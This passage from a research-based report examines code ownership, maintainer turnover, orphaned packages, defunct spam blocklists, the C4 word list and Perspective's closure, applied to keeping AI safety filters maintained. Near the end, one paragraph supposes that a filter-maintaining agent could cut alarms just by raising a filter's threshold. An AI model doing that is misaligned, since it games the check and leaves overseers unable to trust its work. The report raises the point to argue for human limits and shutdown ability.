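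For difficulty alone to explain the sixfold gap at Microsoft, difficult files would need to have at least six times as many bugs as easy ones and be at least six times as common among weakly owned files as among the rest. Both conditions seem plausible, since most files had no bugs and the weakly owned ones were concentrated in a few directories. Controlling for size and complexity removes only some of this problem, because short, simple code can still be hard to get right when many other parts depend on it or the requirements keep changing.

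The bias can also work in the other direction, making strong ownership look less useful than it is, if managers give the hardest code to their best people. Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), in *U Owns the Code That Changes*, mention a study at AT&T whose researchers suspected that experienced developers were getting the more difficult tasks.

Faults may also create minor contributors. When a component fails, a developer from another team may fix it and then be recorded as having made only one or two changes. Bird and colleagues counted all edits to the source code, so such fixes could have inflated their correlations between minor contributors and failures before release. The fixes are a poor explanation for the correlation with failures after release, which was still 0.70 for Vista, because the edits came before those failures. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of their ownership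 measures, then repeated the analysis with the fixes included and got very similar results. Repairs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the link, although difficult code could still cause both the extra contributors and the bugs.

Before collecting data, Sundelin and colleagues drew a diagram of their assumptions about what might lead a team to introduce duplicated code, which causes trouble when somebody updates one copy and not the other. The diagram included how well the team knows a component and how much it cares about it, neither of which they could measure. They then analysed 31,007 file changes that ten teams made in eight components of a large financial system over 35 months. The same team behaved differently in different components. This fits the idea that people work less carefully on code they know less well or feel less attached to, and it counts against simply dividing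 teams into good and bad.

Borg and colleagues studied how long marginal owners, developers who had made less than 10% of a file's past changes, took to change code of different quality. They matched changes in 40 code repositories from 18 companies to the records of the tasks behind them. Among changes of under five lines, marginal owners' median time was 45% longer in low-quality code than in higher-quality code. Among changes of 20 lines or more, it was 93% longer. Most changes to low-quality code came from developers with low ownership.

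These results suggest how unfamiliarity could do harm, since someone who struggles to understand a file is likely to take longer and may make more mistakes. But the results do not show whether the code was poor because nobody looked after it or people avoided owning it because it was poor. The three researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the tool they used to score code quality, and the repositories belonged to its customers.

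Random assignment, as in Meta's trial of named code reviewers, would be a better test. A company could list its weakly owned components, give owners to a random half, and compare the two groups' faults a year later. None of the researchers discussed here did this. Greiler and colleagues planned to follow what Microsoft's teams did in response to their findings, but teams that choose to appoint an owner may differ in other ways from teams that do not.

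### Editing code and answering for it

Even a solid causal result about editing would not show whether naming an owner reduces faults, because the person who makes most of the changes is not always the person who is responsible. Microsoft's policies favoured strong ownership in Windows, so most of the components that Bird and colleagues studied presumably had a designated owner already. The study mainly compared components that outsiders rarely edited with components that outsiders edited often, and did not test what happens when a company names an owner for a component that has none.

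Two of the open-source projects have different written rules about ownership. Mono's guidelines make the author of a piece of code its owner and tell others to discuss changes with that person, while Jenkins's guidelines encourage shared ownership. Foucault and colleagues found similar patterns in both. The correlation between minor contributors and bugs was 0.56 in Mono and 0.64 in Jenkins. The written rule made no obvious difference, but two projects are too few to settle the question, and the researchers did not find that Mono enforced its rule.

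The person responsible for a module may also contribute mainly by reviewing other people's code. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* covers six releases of two large software systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of developers had written none of a module's code but had still reviewed 21% to 39% of its changes. The usual measures of ownership don't count these people as owners. Modules were more likely to have faults after release when a larger proportion of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. For a safety team, this suggests that an owner who approves changes to a classifier needs to understand it, and that listing a manager unfamiliar with it as the owner would probably achieve little.

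Past edits are also a poor guide to what a developer knows now. Borg and colleagues cite an objection by Hattori and others that a developer who changed a file many times long ago may know it less well than someone who made a few recent changes. The problem is severe when the main contributor has left the company, because the edit record still shows them as the main contributor.

For AI safety, the most important limitation of these measures is that they depend on people changing the code. The thyroid alert in Boston failed because nobody updated its rule, yet these measures would rate a neglected rule with a single author as fully owned. The researchers also counted only faults that somebody had reported or fixed, so a filter that had stopped working without anyone noticing would appear to have none. Their evidence is about mistakes people make when they change software, so it is of little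 use for understanding decay that happens because nobody changes it.

Bird and colleagues recommended that occasional contributors discuss their changes with someone who knows the component better, and that reviewers check those changes more carefully. Greiler and colleagues advised against enforcing strong ownership everywhere, because it stops knowledge from spreading. They wanted teams to find out why a file is weakly owned and to assign an owner if responsibility is unclear.

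Greiler and colleagues suggested giving weakly owned files extra review and testing when a team cannot or does not want to change who owns them. This makes sense whether the many editors introduced the faults or came to repair them. A safety team could start with the classifier code that the most people have edited. Judging by the open-source projects, starting with the largest files would probably work about as well.

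## What happens when the owner leaves, and can AI agents fill the gap?

People who own software change jobs or lose interest, while the software stays in use. Researchers disagree about whether departures lead to more faults. They have clearer evidence that many open-source projects depend on one person, and that often nobody takes over when that person leaves. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, can now help find new owners and do some of the upkeep.

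### Do faults follow a departure?

*Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews Audris Mockus's 2010 study of a large software project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Customers were more likely to report defects where developers had recently left. New arrivals had no such effect, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. The complexity of the code mattered more than any change in staff or structure, but Mockus's measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

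Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied his model to Google's Chrome browser and found something different. Parts of Chrome with more co-owners had more defects after release. But when they controlled for the number of co-owners, they were surprised to find that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues found a third pattern in Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, jQuery and Rails. They divided each project into modules and compared two consecutive six-month periods. Newcomers were developers who worked on a module in the second period but nowhere in the project during the first. Leavers were those who stopped contributing to the project after the first period. The researchers compared the number of lines each group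 added or deleted with the number of bug fixes after release, relative to the module's size.

Modules where newcomers were more active needed more bug fixes, and the link was statistically significant in three of the five projects. Leavers' activity was not significantly linked to bug fixes in any of them, even in Angular.JS, where one major contributor had stopped work six months before the release.

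However, the activity of people who stayed throughout was linked to bug fixes in four of the five projects. Newcomers may therefore have been working on the modules that needed the most work from everyone. The researchers tried to separate the influences with regression, but the measures overlapped too much to give usable results, so their evidence that newcomers cause faults is weak.

The circumstances of the departures may explain some of the disagreement. Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing quickly. Someone who loses their job may have little time or reason to hand over what they know, and their remaining colleagues may already have too much to do. A growing team has more people to take over. Newcomers' work also differs. A company can give them easy tasks, while open-source volunteers mostly choose their own.

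The studies also measured different things. Mockus and the Chrome researchers counted defects that customers or users reported, while Foucault and colleagues counted repairs. Like the ownership studies, all three studies missed faults that nobody noticed.

A good handover can preserve some of the knowledge. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021) reviews a study in which researchers recommended a successor for each abandoned file, then compared their choices with the people who later changed it. The recommended successors would have reduced the median loss of knowledge by about 25%. The reviewer doubted that a record of file changes captures who knows what, but had no better measure to suggest.

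### How often does somebody take over?

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It identified each project's core developers, the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half its files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

The researchers found that 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers at some point. Of these, 128 survived because at least one new core developer took over, and in 86% of those cases only one did. In one project, composer/satis, the two core developers stopped in August and December 2015, and nobody replaced them until January 2017.

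The researchers also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project. Most had known when they started contributing that the project might be discontinued, and their main reason for helping was that they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Fewer people could step in to maintain a safety filter, because the people it protects usually cannot see its code and may not know it exists, so someone inside the company has to appoint the new owner.

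Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Myth* on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. According to the paper's full title, it is a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, but the figures are bleaker than in the earlier study. Nearly 90% of the projects had lost their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new one. Of the projects that lost their core developers, 70% did so within three years of starting. The projects that recovered tended to be older and to have more contributors.

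| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Recovered | 128 (41% of those) | 8,849 (27% of those) |
| Lost them and did not recover, as a share of all projects | 10% | 65% |

Popularity accounts for some of the gap, but the definitions probably matter too. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. This definition doesn't count a project's only developer as gone if they quit and nobody changes the project again. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year, which includes developers of silent projects but also people on a long break. In the earlier study, about 18% of core developers had gone more than a year between changes and then come back.

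Some abandoned projects may also be finished, or no longer useful to anyone. This is the strongest argument for calling the danger a myth, though Nourry and colleagues do not make it.

In *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, Zimmermann (2020) found about 50,000 packages (reusable pieces of software) that at least two active projects with different owners depended on. Of these, 18% had only ever had one contributor.

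Many more relied on one person to accept changes. A third of the packages belonged to an organisation with at least two public members. Of the remaining two-thirds, only a third appeared to have two or more people with access. This implies that about 45% of the packages (0.67 × 0.67) depended on one person's access. Zimmermann thought his method was more likely to overcount maintainers than to undercount them. Programmers in several languages have formed groups that adopt unmaintained packages, so that one person's disappearance does not lock everyone else out. A safety team can get the same benefit by giving at least two people permission to change each filter.

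### Owner records go out of date

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a public file that lists who maintains each part. In *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction*, Corbet (2021) compared the file's 2,280 entries with the project's record of who had done any work. Of these entries, 367 (16%) named no maintainer, or named one who had never appeared in that record. Many of the 367 covered hardware that few people still used.

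To find the more worrying cases, Corbet looked for parts with at least 50 changes in the previous year whose listed maintainers were missing or had been inactive for six months. He found 30. In eight, somebody else had taken over and the record was wrong. Seventeen seemed to have no real maintainer, including the code behind /proc, which programs use to get information about the running system. As Corbet put it, "everybody depends on it, but nobody has taken responsibility for its maintenance."

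Activity records can be wrong too. A developer replied that one of the seventeen did have an active maintainer, who had used a slightly different email address for his changes. Corbet's script had treated the two addresses as different people.

Out-of-date records can also send work to the wrong people, because kernel developers use the MAINTAINERS file to decide who should review a change. Bulwahn (2021), in *Related work to MAINTAINERS truth and fiction*, cites a thesis by Pia Eichinger, who found that about 20% of changes had gone in by the wrong route, judged strictly by the file. She cautioned that the actual division of work among developers is more complicated than the file shows.

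Ahlgren and colleagues recorded about 10,000 ownership changes in four months among some 100,000 scheduled data pipelines at Facebook, which are programs that regularly move or process data. Facebook was making a special effort to improve its ownership records at the time, and on some days several hundred pipelines changed owner. The figure suggests a large backlog of unsuitable owners, but it does not show how quickly records normally become outdated.

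Yelp, a business review site, began allowing only official engineering teams to be owners because individuals moved or left, and some groups had invented names, such as "Super Friends plus Julia", that were hard to match to a real team. Yelp now takes team membership from its personnel software. It also checks regularly that each team's chat channel and task tracker still work, and automatically sends the manager a task if they do not.

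By contrast, the Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires a maintainer to be a human, because developers cannot build trust with a mailing list. It also says that even trivial code should have at least two maintainers, so that people can take holidays and train successors. A group address does not always mean neglect, though. One of Corbet's 30 entries listed only a company's support address, but people at that company were actively reviewing changes.

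A safety team could combine the two approaches by listing a team and two named people in the register and having the company's personnel software update it. If one of the two resigns, the other still knows the filter, and the resignation triggers a request for a replacement.

### How software can suggest a new owner

Facebook built a system called Ownesty to suggest a suitable owner for each asset. It works in five steps:

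1. It collects the current owner records, some from notes inside the assets and some from logs of people at work.
2. It gathers evidence about who deals with each asset, such as which engineer has carried out administrative tasks on a database.
3. It matches this evidence with past cases in which people accepted or rejected a suggested owner, and uses them to train a model for that type of asset.
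4. It narrows the field to between 3 and 100 plausible candidates, ranks them, and gives a reason for each suggestion.
5. A person accepts or rejects the suggestion. Accepting it changes the owner record, and either decision can become new training data.

The engineers preferred simple models, such as short decision trees, because people have to understand a suggestion before they can judge it. They published no accuracy figures. They described cases that software cannot settle, such as those where the best candidate has just left or several people are equally suitable. People can also refuse ownership or pass it to someone else for reasons that don't appear in any log.

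*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, November 2026) tests a newer approach, which uses AI agents to work out who should hear about a security problem in a cloud resource, such as a database or server that a company rents from Amazon. The researchers work for Sola Security, which sells security software.

Their system first studies how an organisation records its work, such as whether a label on a server usually leads to a particular code repository. It turns each pattern into a search procedure, which it tests on the organisation's data. Then, for each resource, a group of agents looks through tickets, code changes, staff directories and activity logs. Fixed rules, not the language model, determine whether the evidence is good enough and how much confidence to assign.

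The researchers compared it with a general coding agent on 100 resources in one organisation. No list of true owners existed, so they combined the two systems' suggestions and had a language model check the evidence for each person. They then gave each confirmed person a weight. Someone who built or ran the resource usually counted as 1, someone who worked on its surroundings as 0.5, and people with weaker links as less. The main measure was

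weighted recall = weight of the confirmed people a system found ÷ weight of the confirmed people either system found

Suppose two people maintain a resource (weight 1 each) and a third works on its surroundings (weight 0.5). A system that finds one maintainer and the third person scores 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%.

Across all resources, the specialised system scored 92.1% and the general agent 54.8%. They did about equally well when a person's name appeared on the resource or in its records, finding 47 and 48 of 49 such people. On resources with no named owner, the specialised system found 117 of the 123 people who had worked directly on them, and the general agent found 47. The specialised system also cost slightly less per resource ($0.63 versus $0.68), not counting the initial study of the organisation.

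The comparison favoured the specialised system in some ways. The general agent received no definition of ownership and no information about the organisation, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. Both systems and the checker used the same language model, and the researchers did not compare the checker's judgments with human reviewers' at scale. The 92.1% recall figure excludes any owner that both systems missed, so the true recall may be lower.

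Even perfect recall would not settle who is responsible. The two systems together found 230 confirmed links between people and resources, or more than two people per resource. These people were connected to the resource but had not necessarily agreed to look after it. If a company sent them all the same warning, each might leave it to the others, like Darley and Latané's bystanders. Somebody still has to choose one of them and get that person's agreement.

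Gilat and colleagues never count a software account as an owner. When an automated process created a resource, their agents look for the code change or ticket that started it and treat the people named there as candidates. This works as long as a person appears somewhere in those records.

### When nobody wants the job

Debian and Fedora, two Linux-based operating systems, have formal procedures for software without an owner. Each consists of thousands of packages with their own maintainers, and both call a package "orphaned" when its maintainer gives it up.

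A Debian maintainer can keep looking after a package while asking someone else to adopt it, or can orphan it immediately. To orphan it, the maintainer lists the project's quality assurance group as the new maintainer and files a public report whose title begins "O:" (Debian, *Orphaning a package*). In Fedora, the maintainer presses an "Orphan" button and announces the decision on a mailing list (Fedora, *Package Orphaning Process*). Open bug reports then move to a placeholder account.

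Both projects also have to deal with maintainers who disappear without notice. Under Fedora's *Non-responsive maintainer policy*, a developer asks publicly whether anyone can reach the missing person. After a week, the developer can take the case to a steering committee, which approves it after three days if at least one member votes in favour and nobody votes otherwise. Debian developers are more cautious about taking packages from people. In Debian's *ITN procedure?* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, one developer wrote that nobody should orphan another person's package without consent from that person or the team that handles missing maintainers.

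To adopt an orphaned package in Debian, a developer changes the title of the public report so that others know about the adoption and the package isn't automatically removed. According to Debian's *Work-Needing and Prospective Packages*, the adopter should also look for a newer version and try to fix known bugs before officially taking over. In Fedora, any approved packager can adopt an orphaned package by pressing a "Take" button.

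Fedora and Debian differ most in what happens if nobody takes over an orphaned package. Under its *Policy for Orphan and Retired Packages*, Fedora withdraws the package from its development versions after six weeks but keeps it in stable releases that people already use. Anyone who wants to bring it back more than eight weeks after withdrawal has to put it through a new review. Debian has no fixed deadline. If a package remains orphaned for "a very long time", developers consider whether anybody still needs it.

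Debian is patient with orphaned packages, and many have accumulated. Its list shows 1,127 orphaned packages and only 75 that somebody is adopting. One request in Debian's *Packages in need of a new maintainer*, for a library that reads XML files, has been open for more than 15 years. Users keep software they may need, but much of it has nobody assigned to repair it.

The Linux kernel's maintainer list gives each part of the code a status, which distinguishes code that someone is paid to look after from code that receives only "Odd Fixes" and code with no maintainer. Senior maintainers may remove an inactive colleague's name from the list and may delete code that nobody maintains.

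In 2026 Andrew Lunn, a kernel developer, proposed removing a group of network drivers (software that operates a particular device), most of them for hardware from the last century. Glaubitz (2026), in *Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*, quotes his explanation that the drivers had caused little work until inexperienced contributors began using AI and automated testing tools to find faults in them. Lunn wanted to remove the drivers one at a time, so that anyone who still had the hardware could bring one back and maintain it.

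Developers removed a larger set of old networking code from version 7.1, and Leemhuis asked anyone still relying on it to say so, because the project might restore it. In November, Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted another driver, vme_user, which he said nobody used. *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman deleted it because AI tools kept producing useless bug reports about it.

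Deleting an unmaintained driver mainly affects its users, who can complain, whereas deleting an unmaintained safety filter would remove protection from people who may never have heard of it. An AI company could instead set a six-week deadline for finding the filter an owner. If nobody took it on by then, the company would suspend the feature it protects, such as voice conversations in Swahili, until somebody did. This would give managers a strong reason to find an owner, though it would also penalise Swahili speakers for the company's neglect.

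### What changes when agents do the upkeep?

Agents could also repair old software that nobody has time for. Klotz (2026) reports in *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding* that developers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to clean up the driver for a family of old AMD graphics cards. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in one kernel release. In one part of the kernel, these fixes outnumbered bug reports.

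These fixes still take people's time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, a reviewer stepped down because there were too many poor AI-written changes and too few people to check them. If agents proposed one change a week to each of the 400 slices in the earlier example, forty owners would each have ten to review every week. An owner without time to study them might approve them anyway.

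The kernel project has also started to use AI for reviews and no longer requires developers to label AI-assisted work, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. The kernel's documentation still requires maintainers to be human. That rule is meant to keep mailing lists from being listed as maintainers, but its wording also excludes AI agents.

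A person can be on the list without understanding the changes they accept. None of these reports measures how well maintainers understand the AI-written code they accept. In the earlier study of Qt and OpenStack, code reviewed by people without relevant expertise tended to have more faults. That study predates AI agents, but there is little reason to expect such review to work better when an agent wrote the code.

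Agents also weaken the methods for finding owners. Ownesty and the Sola system both infer responsibility from the traces people leave when they work. If one agent opens a ticket, a second writes the change and a third approves it, those traces may not lead to any person. The more upkeep agents do, the more a company needs to record who is responsible for each filter, because it will be less able to work this out later.

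The earlier model of broken slices shows how much agents might help. If each slice still goes 20 months between faults, but an agent tests it daily and repairs any fault within a day of finding it, a fault lasts about a day and a half. About one of the 400 slices is then broken at any moment.

Now suppose the agent's tests cannot detect one fault in ten, such as the new Swahili expression described earlier. If each of those faults lasts ten months, until a public incident, about 20 slices are broken at any moment, nearly all because of these faults. If a person who knows the language also checks each slice every month and finds half of the remaining faults each time, the number falls to about four. These inputs are also invented, but they suggest that owners should spend less time repeating the agent's tests and more time looking for faults those tests cannot detect.

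An agent that maintains filters is part of the safety system, and it can decay like any other part. A new version of its language model might judge borderline messages differently, or a change of permissions might stop it from running. The agent could also reduce the number of alarms simply by raising a filter's threshold. Someone else therefore has to set its limits, check its work and be able to switch it off.

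## What happens to word lists and test suites that nobody maintains?

AI developers borrow many of their word lists, classifiers and tests from other organisations. Somebody has to maintain each original, or it gradually goes out of date. Each organisation that borrows it also needs somebody to check that it works and suits the purpose. Otherwise, the organisation may not notice when the original changes or disappears, or that it was never suitable.

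### The word list behind C4

Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* began as a way to keep offensive words out of the stock-photo company's autocomplete suggestions for searches. Staff chose the words by asking what they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. They acknowledged that the answer was subjective and varied by culture and language, and invited outsiders to add words, especially in languages other than English.

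Google researchers later used the list to build C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a large collection of web text for training language models. They threw out every document that contained any word on the list. A missing search suggestion is a minor nuisance, but a model trained on C4 learns nothing from the documents the filter removed.

Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the word list. They used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

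The filter also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of 50 removed documents and found that most fit the filter's purpose, but they judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

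The word list explains only part of the shortage of minority dialects in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished collection. Based on the removal rates, it would have made up about 0.11% without the list. The rest of the shortage probably comes from which pages the web crawl collected and from errors in the dialect labels assigned by a statistical model trained on tweets.

Shutterstock's list has had little upkeep. Ecosyste.ms' *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats* counts 99 proposed changes, of which the maintainers accepted 18. Proposals took almost two years to close on average, but about a month in the most recent year. A proposal to add racial slurs, opened in February 2022, was still open in May 2024. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor, describes the original as no longer maintained. It combines many word lists from around the web, some also abandoned,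 and has over 50,000 words in 75 languages, which native speakers still need to review.

The losses that Dodge and colleagues found came from the decision to judge whole documents by a list of embarrassing search suggestions, not from neglect of the list. Promptly adding the racial slurs would have made the filter remove even more text. Someone responsible for the decision to use the list this way could have found the problem by reading a few hundred of the removed documents, however well Shutterstock maintained its list. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using word lists to filter web text.

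Another training collection, OSCAR 22.01, relies on a much better maintained list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that the collection's builders identified adult material using the UT1 blocklist, which schools normally use to control internet access. The adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and a named person, Fabrice Prigent, updates the blocklist two or three times a week, which matters because new adult sites appear constantly. But UT1 is a borrowed list, and a site that a school reasonably blocks may still contain text that a language model should learn from. Even when the entries are current, only the people building the collection can decide whether a school's standards suit it.

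### How dead spam filters came to block all mail

A spam blocklist is a database of internet addresses that send spam. Mail servers all over the world consult these lists, and volunteers or small companies run many of them. To check a sender, the server combines the sender's numerical address with the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result, much as a browser looks up a website. If the lookup finds nothing, the sender is not on the list. Many servers take any other response to mean that the sender is a spammer.

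This design fails badly when the owner of a blocklist stops paying for its domain name. Companies that resell expired domains usually direct every possible name under them to a page of adverts. Every lookup then succeeds, so every sender appears to be on the blocklist.

The operator of SpamCannibal, an email blocklist, silently abandoned it, according to Word to the Wise's *SpamCannibal is dead* (2018). It stopped responding in the summer of 2017, with little effect on anyone. Grooten (2018) reports in *Expired domain led to SpamCannibal's blacklist eating the whole world* that the domain expired on May 30, 2018, and the blocklist began to flag all mail. The operator soon recovered the domain, but apparently not for good. In October 2019, Adam Baxter reported in *spamcannibal blocklist is defunct, probably shouldn't be used on signup* that the website of FFmpeg, a video software project,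 was giving him extra checks because SpamCannibal had flagged his address, and that domain resellers had the blocklist's page. In April 2024, his report was still marked "new" and its owner field was blank.

Other blocklists came to flag everyone in different ways.

| Blocklist | Closed | Began flagging everyone | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDB | December 2006 | March 2008 | Unknown |
| blackholes.us | About 2007 | October 2009 | A company that received its old server addresses wanted the queries to stop |
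| AHBL | 2014 | January 2015 | Its own administrators wanted the queries to stop |
| SpamCannibal | Summer 2017 | May 2018 | Its domain expired |

The ORDB blocklist shut down on the same day it announced its closure, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *ORDB Shutting down* (2006). *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reports that fifteen months later many mail servers were still consulting it, some by default, and began to reject every message. About a dozen domains bounced mail from the Linux kernel's mailing lists, according to *emails in jeopardy* (Aarnio, 2008).

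The maintainer of the blocklist blackholes.us had properly given back the addresses of its old servers. *Check your email servers* (Goldsmith, 2009) reports that the company that received them next grew tired of the constant queries and set up a server that identified everyone as a spammer. The maintainer's proper shutdown did not prevent this because thousands of users were still querying the list.

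AHBL's administrators announced their shutdown in March 2014, giving users nine months to remove the blocklist from their filters. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) explains that they then deliberately flagged everyone, hoping that people who lost all their mail would investigate. This often fails because many spam filters add up points from several sources. Suppose a filter marks mail as spam at 5 points and a defunct blocklist adds 0.5 to every message. Most mail still gets through, but a harmless message that would have scored 4.7 now scores 5.2 and goes to the spam folder. Few people would trace the missing message to the blocklist.

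John Levine, who runs a small blocklist, describes in *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015) how hard it is to get administrators' attention. Some had misspelled his list's name in their settings, so their servers were sending useless queries. He slowed his responses, then directed the queries to servers that did not exist. Finally he flagged every sender and blamed "sheer incompetence" in a message for the administrators' logs, but the queries continued for years.

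*DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) explains how to close a blocklist safely. It tells operators to give at least a month's warning, never to flag the whole internet, and to keep the domain registered indefinitely. It also recommends having several administrators if a person has to handle removal requests.

Users can automatically check whether a blocklist still works. By convention, a working blocklist always lists the test address 127.0.0.2 and never lists 127.0.0.1. If both appear, the blocklist is flagging everyone, and if neither does, it is empty or switched off. Levine suggests that mail software run this check once a week and stop using any blocklist that fails.

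The daily test of harmful messages suggested earlier should likewise include a harmless one. A company would then notice if a borrowed classifier began to block everything.

Two more recent closures went better. Proofpoint, a security company, switched off the SORBS blocklist in June 2024, and heise online's *Blocked out* reports that spammers were trying to get hold of its domain. The founder, Michelle Sullivan, who was losing her job in the closure, wrote in *sorbs is gone* (2024) that the list would be emptied and the domain moved to servers set up for decommissioning. Proofpoint attributed the closure to the service's "sustainability", which suggests money played a part.

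The German blocklist Nixspam closed in January 2025. Its publisher had withdrawn the year before, and the web host running its servers decided that protecting itself against legal risks would cost too much. heise online's *Spam filter* reports that the host emptied the list but kept it responding for at least six more months, following Lewis and Sergeant's advice.

On February 18, a month after the list was emptied, a user reported that a Fedora spam-filtering package still consulted it (Bieringer, 2025, *dnsbl.manitu.net is out of service*). The report was assigned to Robert Scheck and closed with a corrected package on February 28. FFmpeg's report about SpamCannibal had no assignee and stayed open for more than four years. Two cases cannot show that having an assignee made the difference, and a broken package may have seemed more urgent than extra checks on a website.

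Only SpamCannibal's failure clearly began with a missing owner. AHBL's administrators and the new holder of the blackholes.us addresses acted deliberately. All of these failures did harm because nobody was watching the servers that consulted the lists. Even a maintained blocklist can cause trouble for such servers. In 2025 Spamhaus, which runs some of the best-known lists, warned people who reached its free service through Korea Telecom that they might lose some or all of their mail after September 17 unless they changed their settings.

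### Google closes Perspective

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017. This free service scores text between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and its users included the *New York Times* and other publishers.

Jigsaw's toxicity tool is due to close on December 31, 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool now that AI is more capable, and Jigsaw wants to work on new problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

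A publisher that uses Perspective to screen comments has to find a new classifier and choose new thresholds. Perspective's scores do not transfer, because Jigsaw adjusted them using a set of texts that was half toxic. If the scores were accurate probabilities for such a mixture, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a comment was toxic. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 × (5 ÷ 95), or about 0.21 to 1, which is a probability of 17%. A new classifier adjusted to a different mixture could give the same comment a very different score.

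Researchers have more uses of Perspective API to replace. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. The other 18 were general critiques.

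Using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the model hides the tool's mistakes. Perspective wrongly flags African American English and posts about gay and transgender people as toxic more often than other text, so filtering with it removes more of that writing from the training data. Grading the model with Perspective can't reveal the loss, because Perspective makes the same mistakes when it scores the model's output.

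Hartmann and colleagues found no complete replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are classifiers that anyone can download, so users don't risk a sudden closure. However, users define harm in a prompt, which each team then has to maintain.

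The researchers saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that some comparison with the past would still be possible. They also asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data.

Jigsaw owned Perspective throughout and published more about its faults than most companies do. Jigsaw also made the decision to close it, so naming someone there as the owner would not have prevented the closure. No replacement was ready, partly because of money. Perspective was free, which left little reason to pay for another service, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that research grants usually end long before a classifier stops needing upkeep. They also blame universities and conferences for giving little credit to maintenance.

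Dynabench, a platform on which people write new test questions designed to make models fail, began at Meta. In 2022 Meta transferred it to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies and universities. A company can therefore stop maintaining a shared tool without closing it, if another organisation is willing and able to pay for it.

### Tests with absent owners at Microsoft

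Tests can outlast their authors too. In *The Impact of Test Ownership and Team Structure*, Herzig and Nagappan (2014) studied the automatic tests that changes to Windows had to pass before Microsoft merged them into the main version. The steps in each suite belonged to different engineers, often from different teams. The researchers compared these owners' positions on the company's reporting chart with how well each suite worked.

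They had to separate failures that revealed a fault in Windows from those with other causes, such as an unavailable server. They counted a failure as real only if it led to a bug report, engineers marked the bug as fixed, and the fix changed code. They then measured how many bugs each suite found in total and per run, and how often a run produced at least one false alarm.

The table gives rank correlations, as in the earlier studies of Windows code. The distance between two owners is the number of steps between them on the reporting chart, so two people with the same manager are two steps apart.

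| Owners of a test suite | Bugs found in total | Bugs found per run | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of owners | 0.87 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Number who had left Microsoft | 0.59 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Share who had left Microsoft | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Number of mailing lists named as owners | 0.84 | −0.34 | 0.19 |
| Median size of those mailing lists | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Median distance between owners | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.33 |

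The figures per run are more useful than the totals, which mostly reflect size and use, since larger suites that run more often find more bugs and have more owners. Suites with more departed owners found fewer bugs per run and raised more false alarms. But these links are weak, and they nearly disappear when the measure is the share of owners who had left instead of the number.

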